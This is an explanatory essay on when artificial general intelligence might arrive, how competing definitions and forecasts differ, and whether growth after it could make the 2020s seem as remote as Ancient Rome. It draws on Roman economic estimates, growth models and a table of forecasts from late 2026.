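# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and whether the decade after it could make today's world seem as remote as Ancient Rome

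## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Computer scientists have long expected something like it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". By April 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how the following years might go.

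Some people who expect AGI soon also make a much larger claim about what comes after it. Kokotajlo and colleagues open their scenario by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The strongest version of the claim is that AGI would bring so much change in about ten years that people would look back on the 2020s as we look back on Ancient Rome. The ten years start when AGI arrives, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 can still think that the world of 2055 will be unrecognisable.

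The claim about when AGI will arrive needs different evidence from the claim about its consequences. An experiment in which AI writes a large program unaided is relevant to the arrival date, but it is very weak evidence of how long a hospital takes to adopt a new treatment or a country takes to build power stations.

### Accepting one claim and rejecting the other

People can believe that AGI will arrive soon without believing that it will transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026. She had been on a panel of about ten people, mostly venture capitalists and technologists, at DealBook, a business conference in New York. The moderator asked whether AGI, which he defined as "AIs that can do everything humans can do", was more likely than not by 2030, and seven or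 eight panellists raised their hands. A couple of questions later, he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight out of ten thought it would create more. Cotra was in the minority both times.

Taken literally, the two votes are hard to reconcile. If AI can do everything humans can do by 2030, it can also do whatever new jobs appear in 2033, and an employer would need some special reason to hire a person for them. When Cotra pressed some of the panellists, they backed away from the moderator's definition, asking what AGI really means and whether we don't more or less have it already.

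Cotra says the term "AGI" has become watered down as it has become popular. Futurists once used it for something extreme, while investors now tend to use it for a good current product. As a result, people who believe that AGI arrived last year, and who see the world carrying on much as before, reasonably conclude that AGI isn't very important.

The panel's position can be coherent, though. Somebody could expect AI with the full range of human abilities by 2030 and also expect high running costs, licensing laws and customers who prefer dealing with people to keep most workers employed. Cotra describes a related view among mainstream economists, who point out that electricity, television and computers did not lift growth in the richest economies much above 2% a year. On this view, new inventions keep growth from falling, and AI may be the next such invention.

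Cotra's position is nearly the reverse of the panel's. She didn't raise her hand for AGI by 2030 because she expects it somewhat later, but she thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. She and the panel could each accept the other's date without changing their views about what AGI would do.

### What counts as AGI

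Much of the confusion on that panel came from the word, so it is worth seeing how far the definitions in serious use differ.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, deliberately sets a low bar. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, sets a higher bar. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system with the all-round competence of a typical adult would meet Legg's definition but fall well short of the Institute's.

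Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public and combines them, needs questions that somebody can eventually settle, so it uses checklists. Its easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, concerns what forecasters usually call "weakly general AI". A single system must:

- pass a Turing test, in which it converses with human judges who try to tell whether it is a machine;
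- solve language puzzles that depend on knowledge about the world;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has different requirements. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes its Turing test as a two-hour test with text, images and audio, and with judges instructed to unmask the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model car. A participant in the online discussion *In what year will we have AGI?* summarised the remaining requirements as an average of 90%, with no score below 75%, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects,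 and 90% at the first attempt on APPS, a collection of programming problems.

Checklists settle arguments, but none of these tasks tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar work, so developers could in principle build one that passes every item and is useless in an ordinary office. A Turing test can make the opposite mistake and fail a machine that is capable of the conversation, because its inhuman typing speed may give it away. Another participant in the same discussion thought that judges could correct for this with a more elaborate test, but that nobody would ever run one.

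The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has mostly abandoned the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the term only as a vague label for several milestones and forecasts each one separately. Two of these milestones matter most here.

A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete. The definition doesn't cover other fields, such as law or medicine. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough test, which an AI passes if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The formal definition requires a SAR to match the "research taste" of a team in which every researcher is as good as the best one, while using only 1% of the company's computing power. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, picking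 experiments and learning from the results. A SAR must also be able to do all the company's coding.

A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. To make this testable, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of the US jobs that people can do remotely, if it were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all the jobs at once. The term comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He later added to his *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* that he now excludes narrow experience specific to one job, so a TED-AI may still lack some of what a veteran drone engineer has learned at work.

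**Transformative AI** is a milestone defined by its effects rather than its abilities. In a 2020 forecast, Cotra used the term to mean AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's, so a highly capable system that its owners keep locked in a laboratory doesn't qualify.

A hypothetical system works only through a computer and has no robot body. It outperforms 19 out of 20 professionals in every desk occupation, including AI research, but the best few people in each field are still better.

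| Milestone | The bar | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | The cognitive things people can typically do | Passes |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Passes |
| "Weakly general AI" | Turing test, language puzzles, SAT mathematics, an Atari game | Unknown until somebody has it play the game |
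| "General AI" | Longer Turing test, model car, exam questions, programming | Fails, because it cannot build the car |
| SAR | Research taste of the best human researchers, and all the coding | Fails |
| TED-AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Fails the definition, but might pass the 95%-of-remote-jobs test |
| Transformative AI | An impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's | Depends on what people do with it |

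The written definition and the test in the TED-AI row can give different answers, even though the group behind them took great care over its definitions. Most remote jobs don't need the best person in the world, so a system could automate nearly all of them while remaining worse than the top experts.

The wording of a question can also affect forecasts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answers were 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do the tasks in every occupation, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view on either question.

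### How to read a forecast

In this field, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date of some event, and the event needs to be specified because the candidates could be years apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post of 18 November 2026 on his newsletter thezvi, lists several that people have in mind, including the first system with some particular ability, the point at which humans are out of the loop in AI research, the first large effect on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

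In an invented example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives AGI, by some stated definition, a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. She spreads another 25% evenly over 2031 to 2040 and keeps the last 25% for later dates and for never. The first four figures add up to 50%, so her median date is the end of 2030. Her most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, though she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will pass without AGI. A headline could truthfully give her date as 2027 or 2030, but either would leave out the 25% chance she gives to AGI not arriving by the end of 2040.

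Kokotajlo and colleagues set their scenario, "AI 2027", in the year they thought most likely for AGI when they published it, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025, after many readers had presumably taken the title for a firm prediction.

Real distributions tend to be lopsided in the same way as the invented one. In August 2025 the combined forecast of 1,741 people on the harder Metaculus question had its median in July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before 28 November 2027 and another quarter after December 2041. That forecast is out of date, but its shape is typical, because AGI can't arrive in the past but there is no limit to how late it could arrive. This is also why forecasters quote medians instead of averages, since an average date can't be calculated if there is some chance that AGI never arrives.

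Many forecasts also carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose that the invented forecaster's figures rest on the same assumption. She thinks that there is a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown, through laws or an agreement between companies, and that AGI would then have only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Her overall chance for that date is

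0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

Her median has moved beyond 2030, although her technical views have not changed. Comparing her conditional median with someone else's unconditional one would make the two forecasters appear to disagree when they may not.

Forecasters themselves have been careless about what they are claiming. The AI Futures Project admits in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had not been clear about which sort of forecast it was making. Its supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some members were assuming there would be none. Since that update, all its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They estimate how soon AGI could come if nobody holds it back, which is not quite what most readers want to know.

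### The steps from AGI to an unrecognisable world

A median date for AGI, however well made, covers only the beginning of the strong claim. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies build AGI.
2. AI takes over AI research, and AI improves much faster than human researchers could have made it improve. People call the extreme version an *intelligence explosion*.
3. The resulting AI does research in other fields, such as medicine, materials and energy, and the general pace of invention rises steeply and stays high. This is a *technology explosion*.
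4. The inventions leave the computer. People and machines build the laboratories, factories, robots and power stations that the new technology needs. If machines can make more machines with little human labour, the growth could feed itself, which would be an *industrial explosion*.
5. The products reach ordinary people, and change how they live, work, fall ill and die by enough to make the 2020s feel remote.

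Cotra thinks AI better than any human expert at remote work would probably rely on people's physical labor at first to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, she says, it could be running the factories that make its chips and gathering the raw materials for them.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. AGI might be decades away. Once it takes over AI research, each further improvement might take more resources than the last. It might excel at AI research but still have to wait months for a drug trial. Many good designs could be delayed by a shortage of factories and electricity. Even if the factories are built, they could make products that regulators forbid or people don't want.

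These steps need not happen in the numbered order. In the AI Futures Project's account, AI research is automated before AI matches top experts at everything, and that automation is the main reason AI reaches that level quickly. It is also possible to skip a step. AI that was only as good as a competent scientist, and never improved, could still speed up medicine if a company ran a million copies of it.

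Still, the strong claim needs most of this to go right, and moderate doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about 33%. At 95% a step, it would be about 77%. Two people can therefore agree fairly closely about every step and still disagree considerably about whether the 2020s will ever seem as remote as Ancient Rome.

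## How much has the world changed since Ancient Rome, and how fast?

Economic historians have made rough estimates of the Roman economy, so "as remote as Ancient Rome" can be expressed as a growth rate. To grow by the same proportion in ten years as it has since the early Empire, the economy would have to grow by between 30% and 95% a year, compared with about 3% now. The range is wide mainly because "the economy" could mean output per person or total output. Nobody has good data on Rome, but that uncertainty has little effect on the result.

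### Rome and today in figures

Most long-run comparisons start from the work of Angus Maddison, a British economist who estimated world population and output back to AD 1. Researchers at the University of Groningen continue his series as the Maddison Project. The money figures below are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. A 1990 dollar bought about as much as $2.50 does now.

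| Measure | Early Roman Empire | Today | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | About 230 million (estimates run from 170 to 400 million) | About 8.3 billion | About 37 |
| Output per person | About $700 in the Empire (estimates run from $570 to $840) | About $10,000, world average | About 14 (12 to 18) |
| Gross world product | $105 billion to $160 billion | About $83 trillion | About 500 to 800 |
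| Life expectancy at birth | 20 to 30 years | About 73 years | About 3 |
| Energy use per person per day | About 31,000 kilocalories in the richest part of the Empire | About 230,000 kilocalories in the United States in 2000 | About 7 |

Today's output figures are rough updates based on Maddison's last estimate of world output per person, which was $7,614 for 2008. Growth since then raises it to about $10,000. The lower Roman-era figure for gross world product is Maddison's, which assumes that most people outside the Empire were poorer than Romans. The higher figure is what the world would have produced if everyone had been as well off as the average Roman.

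The life expectancy figure is low because so many children died. A Roman who reached ten could expect to live about 35 more years. Historians infer these numbers from tombstones, surviving census returns from Egypt, and the death rates of later poor populations.

The energy figures come from *The Measure of Civilization* (2013) by Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, who counts food, fuel and animal fodder, among other things. His figures are for the richest part of the West at each date, while the other rows use averages for the world or the Empire. Other estimates of Roman energy use, such as those of the economic historian Paolo Malanima, are well under half of Morris's.

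The Roman output figure matters most for what follows. *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region, c. 14–700* (Milanovic, 2019) reports that almost all estimates of Roman income go back to one that the economist Raymond Goldsmith published in 1984. *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009) explains how Goldsmith built it. He began with 112 sesterces a year for the wheat that an average person ate. Other grains raised this to 130, and other food raised it to 200. He then added 75% for everything else that people bought, based on spending patterns in other societies, which made 350. Another 30 for government and investment brought the total to 380 sesterces per person a year.

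Converting sesterces into dollars adds more guesswork. Milanovic and two colleagues estimated bare subsistence at 180 sesterces, so Goldsmith's average of 380 sesterces per person was 2.1 times what a Roman needed to stay alive. If subsistence is worth $400 in 1990 dollars, a common convention, that average comes to about $840. Maddison accepted Goldsmith's figure but converted it by comparison with a later economy and got $570.

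Scheidel and Friesen estimated the Empire's output in the middle of the second century, when its population was probably at its peak. Using what people consumed, what they earned, and the usual ratio of wages to output in other pre-industrial economies, they put it at the equivalent of about 50 million tons of wheat a year. Asterisk's *GDP* gives this as 680 kg of wheat per person, compared with 390 kg for subsistence. If subsistence is valued at $400, 680 kg is worth about $700. Felice, in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports the same figure from an update of Maddison's work.

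Scheidel and Friesen also have a good argument that the true figure can't be much higher. The Netherlands in 1600 produced about $1,380 per person, but it had only two million people, with peat for fuel, unusually high literacy and less than half the population in farming. It took until around 1820 for the eight richest countries to reach a similar average income with a combined population as large as the Roman Empire's. To believe Rome was that rich, one would have to believe that the whole Empire, Egyptian peasants included, matched the average of Britain, France, the United States and five other countries in the early nineteenth century.

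Maddison put average world output per person in 1820 at about $670, slightly below the Roman figure. By this measure, the world of 1820 is as remote from ours as Rome is, so making today's world seem as remote as Ancient Rome would take no more change than has happened since 1820. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from the Groningen centre that runs the database, describes pockets of growth before 1820 but a world economy that started to accelerate only afterwards. Total output, however, was much higher in 1820 than in Roman times, because the world had over four times as many people as in AD 1.

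### The same rise in ten years

Suppose that a quantity has to end up F times as large after ten years of steady growth. If it grows by a fraction g each year, then (1 + g)^10 = F, and so

g = F^(1/10) − 1.

For output per person, F is 14. The tenth root of 14 is 1.30, so output per person would have to grow by 30% a year to increase that much in a decade. Total output would have to grow by 86% a year if F is 500, and by 95% a year if F is 800.

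Errors in estimates of Roman output don't change the required growth rate much, because the annual rate depends on the tenth root of the total increase. If the average Roman produced $840, output per person would have to grow 28% a year; if the figure was $570, it would have to grow 33%.

The choice between output per person and total output matters far more. Total output has risen since Roman times partly because there are 37 times as many people, and nobody expects the human population to grow 37-fold in a decade. If the population stayed the same, a 500-fold rise in total output would also be a 500-fold rise per person, to about $5 million a year each in 1990 dollars, compared with a 14-fold rise per person since Rome. The 14-fold figure is therefore the better benchmark for whether ordinary life will become unrecognisable. The 500-fold figure suits questions about the physical scale of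 a civilisation in which machines might do most of the producing and perhaps some of the consuming.

Even 30% a year is far beyond experience. At 2% a year, roughly the long-run rate in leading economies, output per person takes about 133 years to rise 14-fold. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris for 80,000 Hours, considered what would happen if world growth tripled from its medium-term average of 3.5% a year to 10.5%. Over a century, this would make the economy about 22,000 times larger. Over the first ten years, however, it would make the economy only 2.7 times larger. So growth could accelerate as much as Wiblin imagined, the biggest economic change since the Industrial Revolution, and still fall a long way short of the Roman comparison by the end of the decade. (Forecasts for an economy with AGI run from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to more than 1,000% a year, as Wiblin said in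 his 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra.)

All of this measures change in multiples. If we measure it in dollars instead, a decade could match the change since Rome with much less growth. Output per person has risen by about $9,300 since then, to $10,000 today. Adding another $9,300 in ten years would take growth of only about 7% a year.

Morris's own projection shows how easy it is to confuse change measured in points with change measured as a multiple. He built an index of social development from measures such as energy use, the size of the largest city and military technology. The Western score was about 43 at Rome's height and a little over 900 in 2000. He told 80,000 Hours that if the recent trend continues for a century, the score will reach about 5,000, which he described as four times as much change as in the whole period since the ice age. That is correct in points, but going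 from 900 to 5,000 is only a five- to sixfold rise, whereas the score rose 21-fold between Rome's height and 2000. The projected century would therefore bring more change than the whole period from Rome to 2000 when measured in points, but much less when measured as a multiple.

Multiples are probably the better guide to how strange a period feels, since an extra $9,300 matters much more to someone who lives on $700 than to someone who already has $50,000. But no output figure measures strangeness. Morris points out that a band of hunter-gatherers could not have had 30 times its output and remained hunter-gatherers. It had to settle down and farm, and in time acquire chiefs and kings. He thinks an economy 30 times the size of ours would require a similarly drastic change. He may be right, but we can't infer from the size of the increase what that change would be.

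### Which past, and over how many years?

Several well-known writers have compared the coming change to the change between a distant era and today. They chose different eras and allowed different amounts of time for the coming change to happen, and people who repeat the comparisons often confuse one with another.

Cotra's comparison with the hunter-gatherer era reaches back furthest. Her date for it was 2050, which means 10,000 years of progress in about 25. This is a bigger change than the one since Rome, but it needs slower growth because she allows two and a half times as long. The world had perhaps 4 million people at the end of the ice age. If they lived at subsistence, output per person has since risen about 25-fold and total output about 50,000-fold. To repeat those increases in 25 years, output per person would have to grow 14% a year and total output 54%, compared with 30% and 86%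 to repeat the change since Rome in ten years. Someone could therefore accept Cotra's claim and still think ten years is too short for a change as large as the one since Rome.

The best-known version of this thought experiment comes from a 2015 essay by Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. In it, a man from 1750 arrives in the present and the shock kills him. In a later talk, which Knowledge at Wharton reported, Urban made the man George Washington and called the time needed for a fatal amount of progress a "Die Progress Unit". Washington could not get the same effect by bringing Leonardo da Vinci from 1500 to 1750, because da Vinci would be impressed but survive. Washington would need to bring a hunter-gatherer who had never seen a city. By this reasoning, one unit once took more than ten thousand years, and the latest took about 250.

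Urban's units are vivid but weak evidence that change has accelerated, because they rest only on his guess about who would die. They also include no claim about a decade. The units could keep getting shorter, and the next one might still take 80 years.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. On that assumption, the century's first decade brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the last, for a total of 20,460.

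Applying the same rule to the past gives a reason to doubt it. If the rate of progress halves with every decade before 2000, the twentieth century amounts to only about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The decade from 2001 to 2010 should then have brought as much progress as the previous hundred years, which included antibiotics, aircraft, nuclear weapons and the computer. Few people who lived through that decade would say it did. Kurzweil could answer that he was thinking mostly of information technology, which did improve enormously, but that is a narrower claim than one about progress in general.

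The thought experiment closest in spirit to the Roman one comes from a February 2026 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. In the post, which Twyman reprints in *The Approach of the 2030s*, Kokotajlo imagines a typical person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so that five centuries feel like five years. He chose that ratio because he expects there to be vast numbers of AIs that think at 100 times human speed or faster. In the first year, England changes its official religion repeatedly, while daily life goes on by candlelight and on horseback. Near the end of the second year, a steam engine appears, pumping water out of mines, but it doesn't seem important. The person last feels at home in the third year, which ends in 1820.

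Kokotajlo's version improves on the others because it describes what living through the change might be like, including long stretches in which the most important event looks minor. It is still an analogy. AIs that think 100 times faster don't make wheat grow or concrete set any sooner. (*The Renaissance Foom and the Double Ouroboros*, an essay on LessWrong, stretches the same exercise back to 1340.)

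None of these four uses Rome. The writer Erik Hoel uses it as an objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Futurists have their heads in the clouds*, where he suggests that Cicero would still recognise a good deal of modern life.

### Has growth accelerated before?

Growth of 30% a year would be easier to believe if the growth rate had already risen many times over. According to one respectable theory, it has, and it would naturally keep rising.

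The economist Michael Kremer set it out in a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He started from the fact that a new idea takes about as much work to discover however many people use it. A better plough invented in one village can help every village. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people will improve its technology twice as fast. In a poor farming society, better technology produces more food, so more children survive, until income per person falls back near subsistence. The larger population then comes up with more ideas.

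Put together, these assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size:

(growth rate of P) = k × P.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. For example, a hypothetical population of 250 million, initially growing by 0.05% a year, would take 1,000 years to reach 500 million, another 500 to reach a billion and another 250 to reach two billion. Because the intervals keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population.

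Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in step with population for most of history, until well into the twentieth century. He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the ice age had isolated five populations from one another, in Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people means more ideas, the largest landmass should have ended up with the most advanced technology. By 1500 technology ranked in the predicted order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases are not many, and the landmasses also differed in their crops and animals, but this is better evidence than a curve fitted to guessed populations.

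The loop broke when people became rich and began to have fewer children, so additional output stopped producing additional people. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and is now below 1%. On this argument, AI that could do everything people do would close the loop again, because an AI company can turn money into more AI workers. Cotra stresses that "everything" has to include the physical work of making more chips and robots.

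David Roodman, an economist then working with Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of this idea to gross world product from 10,000 BC to the present in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without its random element, his model makes the growth rate of output proportional to output raised to some power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth accelerates, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the present growth rate. With B at 0.5, for illustration, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double, and if output is now growing by 3.5% a year, it becomes infinite in 57 years. Roodman estimated B from the data and added random shocks, so his model gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047.

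Roodman took the prediction of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that such growth must run into a limit that the equation leaves out, not as a literal forecast. He showed that including natural resources could make the economy collapse instead. The model also predicted faster growth in recent decades than occurred. The effect of falling birth rates would show up in this gap, which suggests that 2047 is the date for a world in which the loop had never broken.

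In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted the same history of world output with three periods of steady growth: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and expanded a few hundredfold before the next began. He wrote that this pattern "weakly suggests" another period could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. If output doubled every 60 days, it would rise 14-fold in about eight months.

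Hanson's pattern is only weak evidence of another jump in growth, because two past transitions can't show that there will be a third, let alone how large it would be. Still, his paper is a useful corrective to Roodman's because it fits much the same data without smooth acceleration. On Hanson's view, the growth rate could stay where it is for decades and then jump, and steady growth until then would not be evidence against the jump.

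Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputes the idea that steady growth is the safe assumption. His argument is part of Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, a series of essays making the case that advanced AI could bring explosive growth this century. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth at the present rate therefore can't last even as long as farming has. It must eventually slow down, or speed up and hit its limits sooner.

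This arithmetic shows that we live in an unusual period, but it gives very little reason to expect acceleration soon. It is also consistent with a slow decline in growth over the next thousand years.

### How much weight the old data can bear

The Roman economy is among the best documented of the ancient world, yet Scheidel and Friesen call their own reconstruction of it "controlled conjecture". Asterisk points out that they had only one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt between the mid-first and mid-second centuries.

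Large databases can hide this. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) joins figures from the World Bank, the Maddison Project and Maddison himself into a single series from AD 1 to 2022. Its sources for the year 1 in Belgium, Egypt, Iraq, Portugal, the United Kingdom and several other present-day countries are all the same paper by Scheidel and Friesen, so what look like independent observations come from a single estimate. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines further biases that come from the choice of which year's relative prices to use.

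Some famous graphs are based on even less evidence. *Quantifying Roman Economic Performance by Means of Proxies* (2014) traces one graph of income per person since 200 BC to the economist Robert Lucas, who reasoned partly from the fact that Herodotus and Marco Polo didn't mention huge differences in income between the societies they described.

Circularity is a worse problem for the growth models than inaccuracy. Nobody recorded world output in 3000 BC, so researchers estimate the population and multiply it by an income close to subsistence. Kremer's theory of poor farming societies makes the same assumption about income, so when a model built on that theory fits the data well, some of the agreement comes from the shared assumption. The ancient acceleration in output reflects an acceleration in population estimates, which are uncertain by a factor of two in Roman times. The income estimates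 add little. Felice estimates income per person at about $600 in ancient Mesopotamia and $700 in the Roman Empire, a difference much smaller than the error in either figure.

The acceleration in growth since 1820 is less disputed. Cotra says that even people who think the ancient data are too poor to use accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well below 1% a year to about 2%, though they dispute what this implies.

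Those who expect little change point to the 100 to 150 years of roughly 2% growth that followed. They say someone in 1950 could have argued just as convincingly that computers would end that steady rate. Cotra notes that they also explain their opponents' confidence by saying that people always expect a revolution and always leave out of their plans whatever will cause the delays.

Those who expect explosive growth reply that 2% a year is already very fast by historical standards. Cotra's rough figure for 3000 BC is 0.1%. They think growth has been steady lately because human researchers and workers can't multiply on demand, and they see no reason for it to stay at 2% once machines can do all the work. They also complain that the other side assumes there will be bottlenecks without checking how much those would limit growth. Cotra argues that a particular bottleneck might hold growth well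 below 1,000% a year without holding it to 2% or even 10%.

The steady record deserves more weight if AI is a tool that people use, since it is a record of people using powerful new tools. It is much weaker evidence about an economy in which AI replaces people, because no such economy has existed. But neither side can use the historical trend to predict a transformation within ten years. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and growth in Britain took several generations to reach its modern rate. Morris adds that development has sometimes fallen for centuries, as it did in the West after Rome.

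## When do forecasters expect AGI?

As of late November 2026, forecasts for AGI ranged from 2027 to about 2050. A few AI safety researchers and company scientists, most of whom had revised their forecasts that autumn, gave the earliest dates. The latest dates came from large panels surveyed that spring or earlier.

### Who is forecasting, and what they expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which includes a group of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events). In April and May 2026 the Institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The Institute also asked when this would happen, assuming it did.

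By 26 July 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the easier of Metaculus' two AGI questions, and about 1,900 had answered the harder one. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at the leading AI conferences. They know the technology, but AI Impacts didn't select them for forecasting skill. Its 2023 survey produced the 69-year gap between the answers for tasks and for occupations.

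Individual forecasts need more care because they often come from interview remarks. Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an interview of 16 November, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. In lectures that month, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that any number for the risk of an AI takeover is somebody's subjective opinion, which presumably also applies to his one-in-three estimate.

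Shane Legg's forecast has been unusually steady. In 2023 he already expected AGI around 2028, as he told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Around the end of November, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that he had gone up to 65% after a run of scientific results obtained with AI. The magazine referred only to "AGI", but Legg's 50% was for minimal AGI. "By 2028" could also mean by the start or the end of that year, which matters when the date is so near. He probably means around the end of 2027, since in December 2025 he thought minimal AGI could be roughly two years off, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

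Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has brought his forecast forward much more. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that his estimate went from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 in October. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so the shift may not entirely reflect a change in what he believes.

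Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, endorsed Hassabis's earlier, stricter definition from January in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. That definition requires an AGI to be able to do what Einstein and Picasso did, and Marcus wrote that we won't see such a system this decade.

| Forecaster | Date given | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
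|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Nobody acts to slow development |
| Paul Christiano (Patel) | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |
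| Shane Legg (Inc. Russia) | About the end of November 2026 | AGI, presumably minimal | 65% by 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, easier question | 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | None |
| Demis Hassabis (Tom's Guide) | October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus, harder question | 26 July 2026 | "General AI", including the model car | Median October 2032 | None |
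| Gary Marcus (Marcus) | About June 2026 | The full range of human cognition | Not this decade | None stated |
| Toby Ord | 2 July 2026 | AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science | Median 2038 | None stated |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
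| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The November forecasts, which attracted the headlines, are unusual even among people who work on AI safety. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a consensus in that community that the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

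### Why the dates are so far apart

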